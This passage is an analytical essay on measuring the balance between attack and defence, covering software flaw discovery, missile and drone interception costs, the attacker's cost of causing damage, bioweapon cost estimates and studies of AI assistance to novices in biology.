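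Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which unrepaired flaws make it easier for an intruder to spread. Faster discovery of flaws produced longer repair queues and more compromised systems. In the paper's main comparison, with discovery eight times as fast, the risk score was lower with doubled repair capacity (0.66) than with the network divided into isolated parts (0.83). This supports giving priority to repair, although the paper's abstract recommends isolation and describes it as sometimes more effective than faster repair. The parameters are assumptions, so neither score is a forecast for a real company.

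Attackers can also multiply while a flaw stays open, since one group's success attracts others. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and repair. Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw grows by 50% a week while the share of systems still exposed falls by 20% a week. Attacks then grow by 20% a week, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the exposed share fell by 40% a week, attacks would shrink by 10% a week. Speeding up attackers, discovery and repair by the same factor doesn't change which is fastest, but speeding up only attackers and discovery can sustain an outbreak that would otherwise have died out.

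### Whether anyone can afford the turning point

Even if growth would eventually help the defender, the turning point may lie beyond any realistic budget. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each costs $10,000 to find. Both sides must spend $5 million before further growth helps the defender, and about $10 million before the attacker expects fewer than one zero-day. If the search gets harder as flaws become scarce, in the way described above, the second figure rises to about $70 million. A company that spends $500,000 on searching would only see growth help attackers.

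The total number of flaws is the most important number in the zero-day model, but nobody observes it directly. Two independent searches can give a rough estimate. If each finds 100 flaws and 20 are the same, each search seems to have found about a fifth of the total, which suggests around 500 flaws. But if the searchers used similar tools, the overlap would be misleadingly high and the estimated total too low, so the defender would think it was closer to saturation than it was.

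In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence would have a decisive advantage if tools found a large majority of flaws, faster than developers added new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they report that the security writer Bruce Schneier expected continued progress to make it feasible to find and repair every flaw in a piece of software. They warn that before then, the same tools could help attackers most.

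Chauvin believes AI has begun to move searching beyond the range where attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws. His best guess is that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, together with earlier methods, had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code people had reviewed with it. Under the zero-day model, the effect of such a jump depends on who makes it. Suppose each side had previously found 10% of the flaws, which left 9% as zero-days. If only the defender moves to 70–80%, zero-days fall to 2–3% of all flaws. If both sides move and still search independently, zero-days rise to 16–21%, even though both sides are past the point where zero-days peak.

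He expects defenders to win this search in the long run but predicts a difficult period in 2026 and 2027, because publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. The repair protects users who install it but leaves everyone else in more danger than before. Some industrial equipment never gets updates, and some older devices can't receive them. For those users, a defender's discovery can show attackers a flaw they would otherwise have missed, and further searching won't help until somebody replaces the device.

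## The cost of stopping one more missile or drone

The marginal exchange ratio is the extra defence spending needed to cancel one extra dollar of attack spending, starting from the forces both sides already have. To find it, an analyst adds a little to the attacker's spending (ΔA) and works out the least the defender must add (ΔD) to bring the attacker's success back to where it was. The ratio is ΔD/ΔA, where

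F(A + ΔA, D + ΔD) = F(A, D).

The marginal exchange ratio describes the trade-off in Jervis's arms race, in which a state might need to spend 50 cents or two dollars to offset each dollar its rival adds. It divides the defender's added spending by the attacker's, so a larger ratio favours the attacker, unlike the break-even ratio, where a larger value favours the defender.

The break-even ratio compares totals, which include things the defender buys only once. Suppose a country spends $900 million on radars and $1 million on each interceptor. An enemy missile costs $2 million, and one interceptor reliably stops one missile. Against 100 missiles, the defence costs $1 billion and the attack $200 million. The break-even ratio, attack cost divided by defence cost, is 0.2, which seems to favour offence heavily. But each additional $2 million missile requires only one more $1 million interceptor.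 The marginal exchange ratio, the defender's added cost divided by the attacker's, is 0.5, so the defender would win a spending race from this point. The ratio-form contest has no fixed costs, and keeping the odds even takes θ dollars of defence per dollar of attack, both on average and at the margin.

### Nitze's criterion

The best-known use of the marginal exchange ratio comes from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control. In 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Nitze said in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 that any such defence would have to work, survive an attack on itself and be "cost effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes his explanation that defences must be cheap enough to add "that the other side has no incentive to add additional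 offensive capability".

Reagan made this official policy in a secret directive on 30 May 1985. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) argues that if extra Soviet missiles cost more than the defences needed to defeat them, the Soviet Union would have a powerful incentive not to build them. The marginal exchange ratio must therefore be below 1. If a missile costs $20 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the ratio is 0.5 and the defence meets the criterion.

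An enemy can also respond with something cheaper than a missile. In 1986 Nitze restated the criterion to include the cost of countermeasures. Suppose the enemy can build a decoy for $1 million, and the defender, unable to tell it from a warhead, must spend $10 million to shoot it down. The ratio is still 0.5 for missiles but 10 for decoys, so the enemy will buy decoys.

A Soviet source claimed in 1985 that countermeasures would cost only 1–2% as much as the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that countermeasures would probably cost more and work less well than SDI's critics alleged. Even if the Soviet figure was right, it compared total costs, so it did not show what each side would have to pay in the next round.

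Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked the criterion. According to *SDI Briefing*, a January 1987 memo by Tobey and Steiner of the National Security Council staff, he feared that opponents would use it to defeat any deployment plan, because the fixed costs of a first deployment do not fit easily into a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead. The Pentagon was then proposing up to 3,100 interceptors, 2,100 of them on satellites, for $32–60 billion. That is $10–19 million each, but the total also pays for the equipment that tracks missiles and guides the interceptors, so adding one more interceptor would presumably cost less.

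Tobey and Steiner called his point limited but legitimate. They still wanted to keep the criterion, because without it critics could charge that SDI encouraged a Soviet build-up. As with a reusable cyberattack, the full cost matters when deciding whether to start. After that, whether the Soviet Union gains by adding missiles depends on the price of the next interceptor.

The criterion also had a political purpose. Michael Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) that it helped those in the administration who wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, because the ambitious defences their opponents were counting on could not meet it. According to Costlow, Nitze wrote in his memoir that American technology could not meet the criterion at the time.

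### How many interceptors one more missile requires

The cost of cancelling another missile can rise as the attack grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why with a model from Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress's textbook *Combat Modeling*, which they apply to a warship under missile attack. The attacker fires A missiles, and the ship fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

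Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Here D/A is the number of interceptors aimed at each missile. A missile gets through only if all of its interceptors miss. The following examples use Q = 1 and P = 0.8, so a missile has a 20% chance of surviving one interceptor and a 4% chance of surviving two.

| Missiles | Interceptors | Expected hits | Share that hit | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 89% |
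| 20 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 99% |
| 40 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 99.99% |

The result of the doubling test depends on how success is measured. Doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number of hits but leaves the share that hit unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe count hits, and conclude that missile defence is probably a case of purely offensive scaling, in which growth always helps the attacker. An analyst who used the share instead would conclude from the same formula that scale makes no difference. The number of hits is the better measure of danger to a ship or a city, because the damage depends on how many missiles land. The share is more useful to an attacker who wants to know how likely each missile is to hit.

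Now suppose the defender wants to keep expected hits at 2 or fewer. It needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles and 33 against 20. With 33, it can aim two at each of 13 missiles and one at each of the other seven, which leaves 13 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.2 = 1.92 expected hits. The second 10 missiles therefore require 23 more interceptors.

| Missiles | Interceptors needed | Interceptors per missile | Extra interceptors per extra missile, compared with the row above |
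|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | |
| 20 | 33 | 1.65 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 263 | 2.63 | 3.3 |

The defender's burden grows because it must stop 80% of 10 missiles but 98% of 100. If missiles and interceptors cost the same, the marginal exchange ratio between 10 and 20 missiles is 2.3. The slight fall from 2.3 to 2.2 comes from rounding up to whole interceptors. A defender willing to let 20% through at any scale would need one more interceptor for each extra missile, so its ratio would be 1.

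In the model, the ship fires all its interceptors at once. A defender with enough time can fire once, see which missiles survive and fire again at those. Against 20 missiles, it would fire 20 interceptors, leaving four missiles on average, and then fire one more at each survivor. On average, it would use 24 interceptors and suffer 0.8 hits, a better result than firing 33 together. But a fast missile may leave no time for a second shot, and the ship would need spare interceptors in case more than four missiles survived.

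The model also has only one target, whereas an attacker can choose among the many targets in a country. If five cities each need their own short-range interceptors, an extra enemy missile that could strike any of them may require an extra interceptor at each one.

### Filling the sky

If defenders could eventually block every path to the target, growth would start to help them, as it does in the invasion model. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptor missiles can do this. A ship would need a virtual wall of interceptors, and even with an unlimited supply, they would interfere with or mistakenly destroy one another. Ships also have limited room to store and launch them.

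Drones might be able to form such a wall, because they can hover in one area, coordinate their movements closely and take on several attackers in turn. Suppose only 200 attacking drones can reach a target's airspace each minute without colliding, and each defending drone can reliably shoot down two a minute without being lost. Then 100 defenders with enough ammunition can protect the target from a swarm of any size, while 50 defenders would let through up to 100 drones a minute.

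This depends on the defenders surviving. If each one destroys itself along with its target, 100 defenders will last half a minute, and the defence again needs a new drone for every attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe say an eventual shift towards defence is plausible but far from certain. They also note that guns or other weapons could matter more than defensive swarms, which would make their analysis less relevant.

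### What missiles, drones and interceptors cost

The Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone, is the usual example of a cheap weapon that forces a defender to spend heavily. Russia has used it against Ukraine, and Iran used it in its war with the United States and Israel that began in February 2026. Jacobin's *David and Goliath* (2026) reports that most sources put the cost of making one at $20,000–50,000, though one writer suggests it could be as low as $4,000.

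American forces often fired Patriot missiles at these drones. The PAC-3 MSE, a current Patriot interceptor, cost $3.9 million in May 2026 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The United States and its Gulf partners also use THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights. Its interceptors cost roughly $12 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*.

Ballistic missiles are much more expensive than drones. *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025), by JINSA, a think tank that favours close military ties between the United States and Israel, estimates that the 574 medium-range missiles Iran fired at Israel in June 2025 cost $1.1–6.6 billion, or $1.9–11.5 million each.

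The number of shots per target is harder to establish than the price. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumed that American forces in 2026 fired once, checked the result, and fired again if necessary. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* gives no average number of shots, but with an 80% chance of success per shot and at most two shots, the average would be 1.2, which is the figure used in the table.

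| Interceptor and target | Price of interceptor | Price of target | Defence dollars per attack dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot against Shahed-136 | $3.9 million (May 2026) | $20,000–50,000 (2026) | 94–234 |
| Patriot against medium-range ballistic missile | $3.9 million (May 2026) | $1.9–11.5 million (June 2025) | 0.4–2.4 |
| THAAD against medium-range ballistic missile | $12 million (2026) | $1.9–11.5 million (June 2025) | 1.3–7.5 |

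These are approximate marginal exchange ratios for a defender that already has the radars and launchers. They are slightly too low, because 4% of the extra targets would still get through. The Patriot is very poor value against drones, but it may cost less than the ballistic missiles it stops. Iran's costs are too uncertain to say which side has the advantage when Patriots are used against ballistic missiles.

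Defending the whole United States from orbit would be far more expensive. President Trump's planned Golden Dome system would include satellites that shoot down missiles soon after launch. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with broadly the capabilities Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the office assumed countering as many as 10 intercontinental missiles at once could require about 7,800 armed satellites, or 780 per missile. So many are needed because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

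Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. If the number of satellites had to grow in proportion to the attack, preparing for an eleventh missile would cost another $17 billion, or $69 billion over 20 years with replacements. For a missile that cost $100 million, the 20-year figure would give a marginal exchange ratio of nearly 700. The ratio would be much lower for missiles launched hours apart, because other satellites would move into position between launches.

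The total cost of Golden Dome is uncertain because the government has not published a full design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts it at $185 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) says this figure is widely viewed as far too low. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein objects that outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems. The defence budget analyst Todd Harrison had estimated about $3.6 trillion over 20 years, according to Responsible Statecraft.

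Without the interceptors in space, the budget office's figure falls to $448 billion. Defense One (2026) quotes Guetlein as telling lawmakers that those interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable. This condition is weaker than Nitze's, because a system could fit within the American budget and still cost an enemy very little to overwhelm.

### Does the cheap drone win?

The gap between the price of an interceptor and the price of the drone or missile it is fired at is real, but it leaves out what the drone or missile would have hit. Many commentators conclude from this gap alone that offence has the advantage. Pearls and Irritations' *The Iran war shows cheap missiles beat expensive defences*, for example, describes every $4 million interceptor fired at a $200,000 missile as "a small fiscal defeat".

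CSIS estimated $2.2–5.1 billion of damage to 122 structures on American bases in 2026, or $18–42 million per structure. Suppose a $3.9 million Patriot has an 80% chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise destroy one of these structures. Firing it prevents $14–33 million of damage on average, even if the drone cost only $20,000. If the drone might miss, firing is still worth the money as long as the drone's chance of destroying the structure is above about 27% at the low estimate of damage, or 12% at the high one.

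The same comparison for the June 2025 war favours the defenders even more. JINSA estimates that air defences prevented $15 billion of property damage and saved Israel a net $13.4–13.5 billion, which implies that the interceptors cost about $1.5 billion. The damage estimate depends on guessing where the missiles would have landed, but it would have to be about ten times too high for the interceptors to have cost more than the damage they prevented. The estimate also leaves out the lives saved.

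Costlow argues against Nitze's criterion by pointing to the value of what is defended. If the United States shot down 10 North Korean warheads heading for its cities, he argues, nobody sensible would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads. He adds that officials do not reject tanks or fighter planes because a cheaper weapon can destroy them. He is right that a high marginal exchange ratio is no reason to leave a city undefended. But Nitze was concerned with how the Soviet Union would respond, and a defence that is well worth using against today's missiles can still give an enemy a reason to build more. Costlow's better reply to that concern is that the enemy may lack the money to build more, or may already believe its missiles can get through.

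Stocks can matter more than prices in a war lasting weeks. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, while an engineer with the right parts could assemble 12 Shaheds in a ten-hour shift, according to a military expert quoted by IBTimes UK. At that rate, 50 engineers could assemble as many Shaheds in one shift as Lockheed Martin made interceptors all year. A defender that has run out of interceptors cannot buy more at any price until the factory delivers them, so the marginal exchange ratio is effectively infinite until then.

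According to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, the United States had an estimated 534 THAAD interceptors before June 2025, reportedly used more than 150 that month, and expected no new deliveries until April 2027. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* later put the US stock at about 250 THAAD interceptors and fewer than 1,000 Patriots. JINSA estimates, as reported by Fox News, that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriots and that the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had used roughly 75%. Israel also showed signs of rationing and chose not to intercept some cluster munitions. Interception rates were still high, which shows that a defence can perform well while running out of interceptors.

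Shortages affect attackers as well. JINSA estimates that Iran used a third to a half of its medium-range ballistic missiles in June 2025. In 2026, Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80–90% after the first days of heavy fighting, while American and allied aircraft gained control of the air and switched to cheaper bombs. CSIS prices a guided bomb at about $100,000. If one bomb destroys a store of ten drones, it costs $10,000 per drone destroyed, which is less than the price of each drone. Only a defender that can reach the enemy's launchers and stores can destroy weapons this way.

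A cheaper interceptor can bring the ratio below one against the same drone. Ukraine defends against Shaheds with guns, mobile fire teams and interceptor drones as well as missiles. Suppose an interceptor drone costs $10,000 and hits half the time, and the defender can keep trying until one succeeds. The defender will use two on average, costing $20,000. Against a $35,000 Shahed, the marginal exchange ratio is about 0.6, compared with 134 for the Patriot.

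The United States sent thousands of Merops interceptor drones, developed with Ukrainian fighters, to the Middle East after the war began. Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* reported in April 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone had used them. The article also describes lasers that would cost $3 a shot. The Pentagon spent over $1 billion on them in one year but could not yet intercept drones cheaply. If such a laser shot down 1,000 drones, that year's research alone would have cost over $1 million per drone, although each further shot would cost $3.

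None of these cheaper weapons solves the problem of ballistic missiles, for which Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. A defender could therefore spend less on stopping drones than the attacker spends on them and still run out of interceptors for missiles, especially if it had already fired many of its Patriots at drones.

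## The attacker's cost of causing a given amount of damage

Moorhouse's first suggested measure is how much an attacker must spend to cause $1 million of damage once defenders have adjusted. This accounts for damage, which a comparison of interceptor and drone prices leaves out. It is easier, though, to start by measuring the attacker's cost against current defences.

Write L(A, D) for the expected damage when the attacker spends A and the defender spends D. The attacker's cost of damage is the least an attacker must spend to cause a stated amount of expected damage, H:

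C(H, D) = the smallest A for which L(A, D) ≥ H.

A lower cost means an easier attack. If no amount of spending would cause that much damage, the cost is infinite.

The attacker's cost depends on the value of what they could destroy and on how hard it is to get through the defences. Suppose a successful attack destroys its target, a failed one does no harm, and the ratio-form contest holds with θ = 1. The defender spends $1 million, and the attacker wants to cause $1 million of expected damage.

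| Value of the target | Chance of success the attacker needs | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50% | $1 million |
| $10 million | 10% | $111,000 |
| $100 million | 1% | $10,100 |

Offensive effectiveness is the same in every row, but the attacker's cost falls by 99%, which matters to anyone worried about harm. A fall in this cost over time doesn't prove that attackers have better tools, though, since companies may have put more of their data in one place.

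### Cheap attempts and cheap damage

Causing damage can be expensive even when each attempt is cheap, because most attempts may fail. Suppose a fraudster pays $1,000 for each attempt to steal $500,000 from a bank, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The expected damage from each attempt is $500, so causing $1 million of expected damage takes 2,000 attempts and costs $2 million.

Damage per dollar is a better guide than the cost of an attempt, but it can change with the size of the attack. Suppose technology X needs no preparation and costs the attacker 50 cents per dollar of damage, while technology Y costs $5 million to develop and then one cent per dollar of damage.

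| Expected damage | Cost with X | Cost with Y | Damage per dollar with X | Damage per dollar with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | $5.01 million | $2 | $0.20 |
| $10 million | $5 million | $5.1 million | $2 | $1.96 |
| $100 million | $50 million | $6 million | $2 | $17 |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $15 million | $2 | $67 |

X is cheaper than Y for damage below about $10.2 million and more expensive above it. At Moorhouse's $1 million, Y costs ten times as much as X, so X looks like the greater danger. At $1 billion, Y costs 3% as much as X. An insurer of small shops and a government planning for catastrophes should therefore choose different values of H, and an analyst who reports only one value could mislead either of them.

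The choice of H also affects how large a technical advance appears. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper AI training. The "access effect" is a fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is the improvement in performance that a fixed budget can buy.

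Lowering the cost of developing Y can bring in new attackers and make existing ones more dangerous. If that cost fell to $500,000, the cost of causing $1 million of damage would fall by 90%, from $5.01 million to $510,000. The cost of causing $1 billion of damage would fall by only 30%, from $15 million to $10.5 million. But an attacker with a fixed budget of $6 million could cause $550 million of damage instead of $100 million.

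### Attackers with nothing to defend

The attacker's cost of damage is useful partly because analysts can compare it across very different technologies. Pathogens and computer viruses both cause losses that an analyst can try to estimate, even though neither seizes territory or breaks through a front line.

This measure also suits attackers who have nothing of their own to protect. Tabarrok suggested that the balance between attack and defence might matter little because attackers are also defenders. Invaders must hold what they conquer and hackers must secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier may not change who has power. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, pointed out that this does not apply to someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon.

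Another commenter, Ben Stewart, thought technology could matter for violence by terrorists and other non-state groups even if it had little effect on how often states go to war. He was most concerned about cheap weapons that either cause very costly damage or force others to pay for costly defences. His main example was terrorists' improvised explosives. The attacker's cost of causing a given amount of damage doesn't include what others spend on defence.

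### What the price leaves out

The second harm is the defence burden, which is what defenders spend on protection whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose two countries protect their airports so well that causing $1 million of damage there costs an attacker $10 million. One country spends $1 billion a year on this protection and the other spends $20 billion. The attacker's cost is the same in both countries, although the second country's defence burden is 20 times as large.

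The measure also needs a common unit for deaths and property damage. Suppose one attack destroys $50 million of buildings and kills one person, while another kills 20 people and destroys nothing. If an analyst values each life at $1 million, the first attack does more damage, by $51 million to $20 million. At $10 million per life, the second does more, by $200 million to $60 million. Reporting deaths and property damage separately avoids putting a dollar value on lives, but it may not give a single ranking of attacks.

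Money can't remove some barriers. A rich group can hire people with the skills it lacks, but each new member might talk to the police. Suppose each recruit adds $1 million to the damage a plot could do and has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. Expected damage is $6.0 million with 10 recruits, $7.2 million with 20 and $5.1 million with 40. It peaks at about $7.2 million, so the cost of causing $8 million of expected damage is infinite. Access can be a barrier of the same kind if suppliers refuse to sell to strangers.

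A low cost also does not show that anyone wants to carry out the attack. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) criticises policymakers for treating bioterrorism as an imminent threat of mass casualties with little analysis of who the terrorists would be, what they would want or what skills and resources they would have. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) says there is no evidence of any state programme trying to develop a bioweapon that could threaten humanity's survival, but that an unstable political environment could create a reason to try.

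### Pricing bioweapons and fighter planes

Published estimates of the cost of a biological weapons programme differ enormously. In 1969 a United Nations expert report estimated that a substantial independent capability would require an investment of $1–5 billion, compared with $5–10 billion for nuclear weapons. Consumer prices have risen about ninefold since then. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the US Congress, estimated that enough biological agent for a large arsenal might cost less than $10 million.

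| Estimate | Cost, in prices of the time | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, biological (1969) | $1–5 billion | Research, development and production plants for a substantial state programme |
| United Nations, nuclear (1969) | $5–10 billion | The same for nuclear weapons |
| Office of Technology Assessment, biological (1993) | Under $10 million | Production of enough agent for a large arsenal |
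| Office of Technology Assessment, nuclear (1993) | About $200 million | The cheapest way to make one bomb a year openly |

The estimates for biological weapons differ by a factor of at least 100, mostly because they count different things. The Office of Technology Assessment lists its figure under producing the agent and treats building weapons separately. The United Nations figure covers everything a state would need for its own research and production, though according to a note, a country could make individual weapons for less. Biotechnology also improved between the United Nations estimate in 1969 and the Office of Technology Assessment's in 1993.

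Neither figure is tied to a stated amount of damage, so neither measures an attacker's cost of damage. The nearest substitute for damage is the area one bomber could affect, which United Nations experts estimated at up to 100,000 square kilometres with a biological weapon and up to 300 with a nuclear one. Dividing the investment by the area gives $10,000–50,000 per square kilometre for biological weapons and $17–33 million for nuclear ones.

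These costs per square kilometre are of little use. They attribute the cost of a whole programme to a single flight, and the report warns that the area of effective exposure might be much smaller than the maximum. The report also assumes an unprotected population. The damage differs in kind too, since the nuclear weapon would destroy buildings and the biological one would not. The experts called such comparisons hypothetical at best, because what matters to an army is whether a weapon achieves a particular objective.

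*Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind* (New Zealand Press Association, 1969) reported experts' conclusion that chemical and biological weapons are "not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". No country could rely on them alone, so it would have to pay for them on top of its ordinary forces. A squadron of bombers also costs far more than the bombs it carries. The article also reported the experts' warning that even a developing country could acquire such an arsenal. The two statements are compatible because a country may be able to afford a weapon that doesn't replace anything else in its budget.

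Fighter planes have far better cost records. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects to spend $536.3 billion on developing and buying the F-35, its main stealth fighter, and about $1.93 trillion in total, including roughly six decades of operation. According to GAO, the US government's spending watchdog, the military operates over 800 F-35s and plans to buy about 1,700 more. That works out at roughly $215 million per plane to develop and buy, and $770 million in total over its lifetime.

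Whether bioweapons or fighter planes are cheaper for an attacker depends on whether the attacker already has an air force. A new air force with 24 such planes would cost about $5 billion at the average purchase price, before flying any missions. That is at least 500 times the Office of Technology Assessment's figure for a biological arsenal, so bioweapons look much cheaper for an attacker starting from nothing. An established air force has already bought its planes. If it controls the sky, it could destroy a $20 million building for the price of a flight and one or two guided bombs, at CSIS's price of about $100,000 per bomb, which is much less than $10 million in total.

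The attacker's cost also depends on how much damage they want to cause. Bombing ten times as many buildings takes roughly ten times as many bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that biological agents can reproduce, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. With a contagious disease, causing a million deaths might cost little more than causing a thousand. But reproduction also makes the damage hard to limit, which is a drawback for any attacker who wants to spare their own country.

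Fighter planes also defend, so only part of the F-35's cost is a cost of attack. If half its value came from defence, counting the whole programme's cost as a cost of attack would make attacking with it look twice as expensive as it is.

### Does prevention cost more than attack?

Moorhouse ranked bioweapons as more offence-dominant than fighter planes because preventing most of the damage they cause costs far more than causing it. This compares the defender's spending with the attacker's, so it belongs with his third suggested measure, how much a defender must spend to hold something for each dollar the attacker spends, not with the attacker's cost of damage.

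The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a $500 program could wipe a company's records and cause $1 million of damage, but a $200 backup would prevent nearly all of it. The attacker spends very little relative to the damage, which favours offence. But the company needs to spend only 40 cents for each dollar the attacker spends, which favours defence.

For bioweapons, the United Nations experts estimated that a weapons programme would cost $1–5 billion. They estimated that shelters, warning systems, communications and medical care against chemical and biological attack would cost a developed country of 100–200 million people more than $15–25 billion, which is between 3 and 25 dollars of defence for each dollar of attack. Both costs are in the same year's prices, so inflation doesn't affect the ratio.

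These figures support Moorhouse's claim that prevention costs more than the attack, but not his claim that the attack would be cheap. The lower cost from the Office of Technology Assessment supports both claims. Dividing the United Nations estimate for defence by that cost gives a ratio of more than 1,500, and adjusting for inflation would raise the ratio further. But the cost leaves out weapons and delivery, so the ratio is probably too high for an attack on the scale the United Nations experts had in mind.

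The cost of defence is also uncertain. The experts said that even a complete programme could not guarantee full protection, and they did not estimate what share of the damage it would prevent. If it prevented less than half, preventing "most" of the damage would cost more than $25 billion or might be impossible. But much of the money would have gone on shelters, and a modern programme might find cheaper ways to protect people. The ratio also leaves out the protection this spending would give against natural epidemics.

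Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason for thinking biology favours attackers. They argue that a cure or vaccine takes longer to develop than the pathogen it is meant to stop. If they are right, extra money spent after an attack might not help in time, so a defender would have to pay in advance for protection against many threats that never arrive.

The defender's costs look much better against fighter planes. If it takes ten Patriot interceptors, at $3.9 million each, to shoot down one F-35, the defender spends $39 million to destroy a plane that cost an average of $215 million, or 18 cents per dollar of plane destroyed. If the next plane cost half the average, the figure would be 36 cents. These figures leave out radars and launchers, and ten shots is an assumption, but the defender could fire more than 25 interceptors before spending as much as a plane at that lower cost was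 worth. Moorhouse's ranking seems right for the measure he was implicitly using, though the size of the gap is very uncertain.

### Has AI lowered the skill barrier?

The price of materials matters less if few people have the skill to use them. One worry is that AI could give untrained people this skill and so reduce the attacker's cost of causing damage. The best direct evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

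The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without some of the models' usual safeguards. The other 76 had only the internet. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

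Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

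The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

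For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives an estimated success rate 1.32 times as high, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If every attempt costs the same, this reduces the average cost of a success by 24%, with a range from a 45% increase to a 57% reduction. The trial therefore suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 are very unlikely to have cut the cost tenfold, but it does not rule out that they halved it.

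However, the study measured only part of the attacker's cost. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

AI had a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

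One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI in the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some of what had looked like a lack of practical skill was therefore due to that advice, and models from 2026 gave more accurate answers.

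In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise warn biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' inexperience to keep people safe. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported in *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* that the UK AI Security Institute had found models better at answering biology questions but still struggling to complete a design task from start to finish. Current AI has probably lowered the skill barrier by more than the 2025 trial suggests. But better advice does not always lead to more completed work, and only another laboratory trial could show how much the attacker's cost has fallen.

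### How much a modest defence achieves

The attacker's cost of damage holds defence fixed and asks what an attack costs. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, do the reverse. Their "defensibility" index holds the attack fixed and asks how much a given investment in defence would save:

defensibility = [V(a, b) − V(a, 0)] / U.

Here V(a, b) is the value that survives an attack of strength a when the defender invests b, V(a, 0) is the value that survives the same attack without the investment, and U is the value before any attack. The index is the share of U that the investment saves. Because the index has no units, analysts can use it to compare a power grid measured in megawatts with a water system measured in litres.

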